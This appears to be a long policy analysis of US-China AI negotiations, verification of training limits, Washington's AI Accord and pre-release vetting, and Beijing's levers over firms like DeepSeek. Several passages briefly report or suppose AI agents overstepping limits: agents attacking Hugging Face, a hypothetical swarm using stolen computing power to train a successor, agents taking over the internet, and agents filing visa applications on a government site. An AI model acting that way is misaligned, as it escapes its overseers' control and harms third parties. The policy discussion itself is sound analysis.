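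Zhou treated the new rules as closer to what Putnam calls involuntary defection. That reading was generous to Washington. According to Mint, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce rule, and the Treasury also leads the AI talks with China. After this, Beijing would justifiably distrust a promise to relax chip controls in return for an AI deal, whoever made it.

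Congress could limit the president's power to offer China chips. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* reports that lawmakers plan to add measures on China to the annual defence bill in December. The measures would strengthen oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips and close loopholes in cloud access. If Trump offered China more chips in exchange for an AI agreement, Congress could use these measures to obstruct the concession without voting on the agreement.

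The Chinese embassy plans to meet newly elected members of both parties, an example of the cross-level contacts that Knopf described. These meetings may do little good in a Congress where helping China is unpopular. In May, for example, the two countries agreed to create a board to identify areas where China could invest in the United States without the usual security screening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the plan to be politically controversial in the United States despite Trump's support.

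The Democratic majorities that take over in January could change the American win-set. They may welcome tests and limits for AI companies, which might make it easier for Beijing to get American restraint. But members of both parties want tight chip controls, so Beijing might find it harder to get American chips.

A deal that neither the Senate nor Congress has approved also lasts only as long as the next president wants it to. Trump quickly cancelled Biden's reporting rules for AI companies, and a new president takes over in January 2029. Beijing therefore has reason to demand its benefits early, while Washington would prefer to grant them only after several years of Chinese compliance.

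Agreements are more likely to survive when neither side has to give up much. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described two years later applies the same principle more widely. The principle does not require either military to give up anything it has said it wants, which helps explain why two very different presidents could agree to it.

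Domestic politics also affects Xi's timing, although he does not face elections. A Communist Party congress in 2027 will probably give him a fourth term, and The Straits Times reports that this gives him an incentive to keep relations with the United States stable. That incentive may make him more willing to agree to a hotline or a testing agreement before the congress, but it gives him little reason to accept a deal that his colleagues could portray as accepting American dominance.

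Companies can break an agreement even if both governments try to keep it. Suppose a limit covers twelve companies in the two countries and each has a 98 percent chance of complying for a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all twelve comply is only 78 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 54 percent. Governments would need a procedure for investigating a breach and punishing the company responsible, so that one secret training run did not end the agreement.

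A company could break the rules without knowing it. OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a swarm of agents used stolen computing power to train a successor, a government could be in breach of a limit on self-improvement even though neither its officials nor its companies had chosen to cheat. An incident channel would then be the quickest way to convince the other side that the breach was unintended, so a stricter agreement would benefit from having one too.

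### What inspectors would have to check

Roussel and colleagues concede that a shortage of verification methods could make a moratorium impractical even if both states wanted one. They point to work on the problem by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. An incident channel needs little verification, because some serious breaches will become known without it. Shared tests require evidence that each country tested the model it released. A limit on training needs much more verification, because inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

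Counting chips is the easiest place to start, since a few companies make the most advanced ones. The Straits Times cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress that, by the end of 2027, China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Washington is now scrutinising both routes. But if the forecasts hold, an inspector who counted only the chips that China had made or lawfully imported would miss about two-fifths of its advanced computing power, so the countries that host the rented data centres would have to cooperate too.

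Inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip. At the earlier estimate of 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, a hidden project with a sixteenth of a leading company's computing power would be the equivalent of about 13 months behind. That gap is reassuring for a short pause, but during a long one the project could keep training or acquire more chips, so small evasions would matter more over time.

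Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat. It is harder to tell what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Suppose a country has declared 40 large data centres and hides a forbidden training run in one of them. If inspectors visit eight at random each quarter and recognise the run when they see it, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it each quarter and a 59 percent chance over a year. These inspections would not find a run at an undeclared site.

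In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs without watching them continuously. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could later check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record. His design relies on tracking where advanced chips go, and he left several technical problems open. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated such a system working across rival countries' frontier data centres.

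Limits on self-improvement would be even harder to verify, because an engineer asking a model to improve training code looks much like one asking it to fix an ordinary program. Evaluators inside the laboratory could tell the difference, but Washington is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into OpenAI, or Beijing to let American ones into DeepSeek. Each country could use its own evaluators and share their findings, but the other country would have to trust them. Trump's remark that a leader does not "open it up" suggests he would oppose intrusive inspections even under a deal that protected the American lead.

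The objection that nobody could check an agreement is too broad. It is strong against a permanent limit on self-improvement, but weaker against a temporary limit on the largest training runs, where small evasions would take time to matter. It also applies to the military understanding from Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. An outsider can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike.

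### How long an agreement might take

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024, some of them met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, were among those who signed a statement of red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

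That statement isn't binding, and its signatories did not have to weigh it against a national lead in AI. Its main use is to give officials definitions that experts in both countries already accept. Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, spoke to participants in unofficial talks between the two countries and concluded that the prospects for cooperation had improved within a few months, though state media had reason to sound hopeful just after a summit. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that the federal government might move slowly and that California could begin by building trust and setting its own rules. The state can require companies based there to report incidents, although it can't commit the United States to a treaty.

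Even sympathetic observers expect slow progress. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. American advocates of arms control tend to remember the Cold War as a success, but someone in Beijing may associate it with the Soviet collapse.

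The Cold War also shows that modest agreements can come much earlier than limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy moved at that speed, an incident channel could be running in 2027 and a limit on training would arrive in the mid-2030s. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet by late 2027, governments that waited for a full agreement before restraining their companies would act far too late.

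Domestic rules could also make an agreement easier to reach. If American law required embedded evaluators and incident reports, Washington would have a much better idea of which promises it could make to Beijing and keep.

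## Do governments push their AI companies to go faster?

No federal law in the United States yet requires embedded evaluators or incident reports, so a company that holds back depends on how the government chooses to treat it. The Trump administration's record since 2025 is mixed, although Trump and Bessent talk as if any slowdown would help China. The administration has fought state safety laws and punished a company for restricting the use of its models, but it has also arranged voluntary safety reviews and let Nvidia sell China better chips.

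A government can reward speed, punish restraint, permit restraint or require it. In the repeated game, a reward for racing can make a pause impossible, and a penalty for racing can make a pause hold when it would otherwise fail. Governments can make racing more profitable with contracts, subsidies, quick building permits and cheap electricity for data centres, or by removing safety rules. They can also threaten companies that limit what customers do with a model. To slow the race, they can test models before release, require audits, or limit exports of the chips that foreign rivals need.

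Few of these instruments single out companies that race. A quick permit also helps a cautious developer build a data centre, although a company that has stopped training has less use for one. Pressure to supply the military needs separate treatment from pressure to build, because a company could supply its existing model to the armed forces while training the next one as slowly as it liked.

### The Action Plan and the campaign against state laws

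*White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the three pillars of the White House's July 2025 plan as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three orders on the day the plan came out. One aimed to speed up permits for data centres, and another directed federal agencies not to buy what the administration calls "woke AI". The third, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Tech*, invited groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, cloud services, models and applications.

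The export programme gives companies only a mild incentive to go faster, because they can sell their current models abroad while they delay the next ones. Faster permits matter more because they lower the cost of the computing power needed to race. Under the plan, the government would also evaluate frontier models for national security risks and bring AI into the armed forces more quickly, so the plan combined some caution with military demand.

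The administration has been more aggressive towards the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an order that December, he created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

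Removing a state law lets a company's competitors be less careful, even though the company itself can still choose to be careful. Suppose a state rule works like a penalty of 0.5 on racing, and a restrained company loses 1 to a foreign rival. The threshold for keeping a pause is then (2 + 1 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63. Without the rule, the threshold returns to 0.75, so companies with a weight of 0.7 could no longer keep an agreement that the rule had made possible.

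### The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies to meet military needs.

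Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label could cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract, because contractors might have to stop using Claude in their military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued in March and won a temporary order against some of the measures.

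This is the clearest case of the American government punishing restraint, but the restraint concerned how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Anthropic had not offered to train more slowly, and the department did not complain about the pace of its research. The department also had an argument unrelated to racing, which is that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys.

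Still, other companies could learn from the quarrel that if they pause by withholding a new model from the government on safety grounds, officials may retaliate against their whole business. The military also wants the most capable model available, so a company that depends on its contracts has a reason to keep up with competitors. Both effects are hard to measure. The quarrel did not permanently shut Anthropic out of the White House, since Amodei signed the Accord there in September.

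### Vetting models before release

Trump dropped his objection to reviewing models before release in less than two weeks. He backed out of signing an order on 21 May 2026 and signed a similar one on 2 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the administration's new interest in oversight to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

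The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a review in three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
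3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

All three steps are voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. It also says that the government wants the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly". A developer that takes part delays wider release by up to a month but can keep training. A competitor that skips the review may reach customers first, and the order contains no penalty for skipping it. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that participation may become an industry norm anyway.

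Developers may not learn much from the review. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that agencies will share results only "as appropriate", have no deadline for replying, and apply no published standard that a developer could use to contest a decision. In early August, just after the order's 60-day deadline for designing the framework, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

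Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability would show attackers what to aim for. But secrecy also means OpenAI can't easily tell whether a competitor has submitted its new model, or how thoroughly the NSA examined it, so the review does little to build the trust that an agreement between them would need.

The order therefore permits a short delay in release and gives that delay some official support. The order may also help the security agencies, since the NSA gets early access to models with strong cyber abilities. It provides for limits on how the government can use that access, but the agency that assesses the danger might also want the capability.

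### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord of 29 September 2026 goes further than the June order because it covers training as well as release. It is one page long. As The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it, each company promises four layers of controls:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
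- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

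The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that turning the steps into law later may make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator it finds comfortable.

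That is a fair description of the text, but it leaves out one possible benefit. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could help each company learn how careful the others are. The companies could not safely use the meetings to agree on a slowdown, because a voluntary accord can't exempt them from competition law.

### What has happened under the Accord

On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force adopted a charter at its first meeting and asked the president's science advisers to study three groups of risks: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

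Clayton's tone has been more regulatory than the Accord's. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he is considering mandatory incident reporting. His example was a test in which Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites. He also said the government should avoid holding developers back.

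CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before Clayton's report is due. The Force will probably be able to say whether the companies set up the controls, but it is unlikely to know whether the controls work.

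The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may have more influence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Force and has opened an investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation could give the Accord some indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a charge of deception. But Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, so he may oppose Amodei's proposals.

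The Force is also studying whether existing liability law covers harm done by AI. Liability penalises racing only when it causes provable damage. It would discourage a company from running poorly guarded agents on the internet, but it would do less to discourage a company from risking a catastrophe, because the damages could far exceed what the company could pay.

For now, the Accord permits restraint and calls for care, but companies can still train at any speed. A reporting rule from Clayton would be this policy's first requirement for them.

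### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was much better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there, though it was not the company's best. Nvidia stood to gain a large market. There was also a strategic reason for the sale, based on David Sacks's argument that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

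Heavy chip sales to China could greatly reduce the American lead. In the projection that Scott Alexander cited, they cut the American advantage in new computing power from about tenfold to twofold, or by 2.3 doublings. At 3.25 months per doubling, that loss would eventually take about 7.5 months off the lead that would exist without fast-following. If Chinese developers recover half of that lead by fast-following, the actual lead would shrink by nearly four months, about as much as if American developers paused for four months while China continued at full speed.

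The real loss was probably smaller, because Beijing also restricted what its companies could buy. Even so, a government that wanted above all to protect its lead would have needed a very good reason to take the risk. The sale also made restraint harder for American model developers, who would lose more business to a better-equipped Chinese competitor if they paused.

By November 2026 the administration had become stricter. It had restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Trump ordered action against companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, the third such crackdown he had authorised that year. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department enforces the export controls, reportedly opposed it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*. The government was therefore still divided over how much trade to give up to keep its lead.

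### China's plans, money and chips

The Chinese government spends heavily on AI, though much of its effort goes into using the technology and replacing foreign hardware. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It sets no comparable target for how capable the best Chinese model should be. A company could help meet the adoption targets with models well behind the frontier.

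State funding follows a similar pattern. The third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for semiconductors. A 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies followed in January 2025. Several cities, including Shanghai, give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. The vouchers reward speed most directly, since a company that stops training rents less computing power and so receives less subsidy.

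The Chinese government's chip directives can slow its AI companies down. In September 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and Beijing later told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. If so, the government slowed one of China's best developers in order to reduce dependence on American suppliers.

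There seems to be no public case of Beijing punishing a developer for training too slowly. The lack of one is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States, because Chinese officials can pressure a company in private. Chinese companies are also less able to refuse the security services. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and a Chinese developer could hardly sue the defence ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

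| Measure | Pressure on the speed of building | Pressure to supply the military |
|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan (2025) | Rewards speed, mostly through data centres | Encourages military use |
| US campaign against state laws | Removes rules that could require restraint | None |
| Defense Department against Anthropic | None directly | Punishes limits on use |
| US vetting before release | Permits a delay of up to 30 days | Gives security agencies early access |
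| White House Accord | Permits restraint and asks for audits | None |
| H200 sales | Makes restraint costlier by helping foreign rivals | None |
| Chinese funds and computing vouchers | Reward speed | None directly |
| Chinese chip directives | Slow some developers in the short run | None directly |

### What players do in simulated races

Role-play exercises also give evidence of what people expect governments to do when the stakes are higher. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games, most of which had 8 to 12 players in two government teams and two company teams. Players included people from AI companies, think tanks, university courses and insurers, and at least 39 games had some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

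In most of the games, governments competed through their companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority, they competed directly, often by nationalising a company. American officials often pressed companies to build autonomous weapons, and in quite a few games the companies agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic began much like these games, though governments in the games very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

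These counts are rough, because the facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the games. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and gave each team its own victory conditions. Some of the state backing they observed may result from those rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier version in which each government team consisted of a president and a defence chief, who together are likely to think about weapons.

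The players were mostly Europeans and Americans. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The players' portrayal of a Chinese government that takes safety seriously and works closely with its companies is therefore a Western impression.

Avin and colleagues defend the role-play method with experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the roles. Those predictions could be checked against what happened, but nobody can yet check a game about the final stage of an AI race that way.

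No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This result may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without government orders. But the players faced the choice at the very end of a race, when they were close to winning, and no real company has yet been in that position.

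## What restraint by a Chinese AI company can mean

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, nobody in Washington had ordered it. If DeepSeek halted a training run, outsiders would find it much harder to tell why. Its founder might have become worried, an official might have told him to stop, or the company might be short of chips. A foreign government deciding whether to show restraint in return would want to know the cause, because each of these pauses would end for a different reason.

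### Seven ways to direct a company

The Communist Party and the Chinese government overlap so much that specialists call them a single party-state. This party-state has at least seven ways to direct an AI company, most of which predate chatbots.

The Party expects any company with at least three Party members to have a Party organisation, and the law requires the company to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the Party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private one, it can't legally overrule the managers, but it can pass on the Party's wishes, and managers have good reason to listen. In April 2018, regulators shut down a joke-sharing app belonging to ByteDance, whose products relied on AI recommendations. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised, promised to strengthen Party work in the company, and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.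 But regulators had stopped the app, and there seems to be no public case of a Party committee stopping AI research.

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries rights far beyond its size. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state-backed investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. A director appointed this way hears about plans early and can object to them, especially plans about content, but can't single-handedly make the company build anything.

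DeepSeek accepted a variant of this in June 2026, when it first took outside money. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that most investors had to join a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years. China's national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts the fund's investment at about 1 billion yuan and Liang's control at about 84 percent. If the fund paid the same price as the other investors, it owns roughly 0.3 percent. It can't outvote Liang, so its influence depends on the information it gets and on the backing of the state.

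Registration gives officials more direct control over releases. Under rules that the law firm Han Kun summarises, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. Officials can stop a public launch and compel changes to a chatbot's answers. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the government approved it. The rules for generative AI don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt its review of content to safety. That would require different expertise, and the review still wouldn't cover training unless the government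 also moved it earlier.

Licences matter most when technology or ownership crosses the border. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing gained a veto over the sale by adding recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2026 it demanded that Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Officials can use licensing to block a transfer or attach conditions to it, but it gives them little control over research within China.

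The Chinese state can speed a company up or slow it down through funding and access to computing power. DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State investors supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent of the first round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. The state can withhold later funding. It can also press a company to use Chinese chips, as it did with DeepSeek. But its control over computing power is limited. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese developers still train their best models mostly on advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Beijing can't switch those chips off, so it would have to order the company to stop using them.

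By May 2026, Chinese officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities had also reportedly barred two of Manus' co-founders from leaving while they investigated the company's sale. In September, InternetUA relayed a Bloomberg report that the limits now covered the spouses and children of certain executives. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let the authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving. Exit limits can keep knowledge in China, but they don't stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies, and DeepSeek has lost prominent staff to Xiaomi and ByteDance. The limits could also make it harder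 for Chinese researchers to meet foreign colleagues and draft the kind of joint safety statement that might later support an agreement.

Informal instructions are the hardest to observe. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without formally forbidding it. MacCarthy describes a similar instruction to Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models. The closest thing to a national AI pause came in June 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped their chatbots from answering questions about photographs during the university entrance exam. The chatbots told users that this was to keep the exam fair. The companies acted at the same time, apparently without a published order, and restored the feature afterwards.

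A Chinese founder would be very unlikely to refuse a direct order from the country's top leaders to stop a training run. But in these examples the state controlled launches, sales, purchases and travel. There seems to be no public case of the state halting frontier training for safety, so outsiders don't know how well such an order would work.

### The halting of Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale. China's securities regulator had given its final approval two weeks before the planned listing. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, complained in a speech that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation.

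Four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Ant was funding about 2 percent of its loans itself. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had personally made the decision.

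Regulators then turned to other technology companies. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market power. In July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it sold shares in New York, and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. Growth then weakened, and in 2022 senior officials began promising technology companies support. A final fine for Ant in July 2023 largely ended the campaign. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, which Liang Wenfeng also attended.

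The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation of technology companies tends to swing between neglect and sudden severity. Such regulation would be a poor basis for a long AI pause, because China's leaders could change their minds and end the pause as abruptly as it began. Ant also shows that approval from one part of the state may not protect a company from another. China's national pension fund owned shares in Ant, but this didn't stop regulators from halting the share sale either.

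The regulators had a real concern about risky lending, so Ma's speech is unlikely to be the only reason they intervened. They could also intervene easily, because Ant needed a stock exchange to sell its shares. A company doesn't need a similar institution's permission to start training a model, unless it is short of chips or electricity.

### The July 2026 rules on humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026, five government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer lasting emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. Officials were worried about addiction, harm to mental health, leaks of private information and extremist ideas. According to the Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, the rules forbid content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages unhealthy dependence. Companies also can't train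 models on sensitive conversations. The rules also require safety assessments and special protection for older users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The rules did not ban AI companions, but the largest chatbots began removing them. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped its version in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports what ByteDance and Alibaba told their users:

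- On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, announced that its customised agents would go offline on 15 July. The notice gave the reason as "product function adjustments".
- On 4 July, Alibaba's Qwen announced that humanlike and user-created agents would stop on 10 July, and its wider agent functions on 15 July.

These companies seem to have removed more than they had to. The features they removed let users create tutors and assistants as well as virtual partners, and the rules exempt educational and workplace tools that don't offer sustained emotional interaction. One likely reason is that it was unclear which agents the rules covered. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin find that the rules need better definitions and don't clearly identify which companies they regulate. Removing a whole feature may have been cheaper than checking millions of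 user-made agents.

The companies may also have given up little. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Ma and Zhang (2026) report the technology commentator Liu Dingding's view that the companies probably wanted both to reduce misuse and to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance's notice directed users to a separate companion app, so the company wasn't leaving the business. Someone who read only that notice wouldn't have learned that new rules were about to take effect or how far ByteDance was retreating.

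The case is good evidence that a published rule can make competing Chinese companies change their products within weeks, but weak evidence that the state could get them to stop frontier research, which they value far more than chatbot companions. The rules applied to services for the Chinese public and did not require any company to train a less capable model.

### Decisions, orders and pledges

Restraint by a Chinese company can be its own decision, compliance with a state order, or a public pledge that it has arranged with the state. A foreign government should draw different conclusions from each.

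A company's own decision is evidence of what its leaders believe and what sacrifices they can bear. Zhang Yiming's ban on distillation at ByteDance is a plausible example, because the company accepted slower progress in the hope of doing better research later. DeepSeek might be able to wait even longer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he puts basic research ahead of short-term profit. None of the outside investors in the first funding round can outvote him, and all except the national AI fund must wait five years before they can sell. In the repeated game, he could therefore give future payoffs a high weight, though he might lose researchers to companies that kept racing. If Liang stopped a training run because it frightened him, Washington would learn that someone close to the frontier took the danger seriously, but it would learn little about what Alibaba or Beijing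 would do next.

When a Chinese AI company complies with a state order, its compliance shows what the state wants now and that the state can get at least visible obedience. An order can cover every company at once, so that none has to stop while its competitors continue. But compliance doesn't show that the companies agree with the order, and they may look for a way around it or press officials to withdraw it. Washington would therefore want to know which agency gave the order, whether it covered training, and what would happen to a company that disobeyed.

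A pledge arranged with the state is the weakest evidence of what a company is doing, because Beijing may want it mainly for a foreign audience. It can still be useful once published, because Chinese researchers and officials who favour caution can cite it, and foreign negotiators can learn from it which words Beijing is prepared to accept. Separate evidence is needed to show whether signing such pledges has changed companies' behaviour.

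Central control makes a national pause easier to order, but it also lets all the companies resume together. Suppose ten companies pause independently and each has a 5 percent chance of resuming in a given quarter. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one resumes, and the expected number resuming is 0.5. Now suppose all ten pause under a single government order that has a 10 percent chance of being withdrawn that quarter. The chance that the pause holds rises from about 60 percent to 90 percent, but the expected number resuming doubles to one, because all ten resume if the order is withdrawn. A foreign government that feared any breach would prefer the single order, while one that mainly feared all the companies resuming at once might prefer separate decisions.

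Central control also makes a pause easier to fake. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an announced Chinese pause is real. A real pause would stop new releases, but Beijing could also stop releases in, say, 80 percent of fake ones. Seeing releases stop would then raise Washington's estimate only to about 56 percent. Idle chips in the foreign data centres where Chinese companies train would be harder to fake. If Washington would see them in every real pause but only 20 percent of fake ones, seeing them would raise its estimate from 50 to about 83 percent. The American restrictions of November 2026 could therefore make a future pause harder to check by pushing Chinese training from foreign data centres back to China.

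A reputation for total control can hurt Beijing in negotiations. If an American company broke an agreement, the president could blame Congress or the courts, but if a Chinese company did, many Americans would assume that Xi had approved. They would sometimes be wrong, because the Chinese state is less unified than they assume.

### China has a Level II too

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) showed how ministries and provinces bargained over large energy projects. Bodies of equal rank couldn't give each other orders, so a project could stall for years unless the leaders intervened. Xi has since concentrated much more power at the top. Even so, an AI pause would affect the interests of many parts of the state in different ways.

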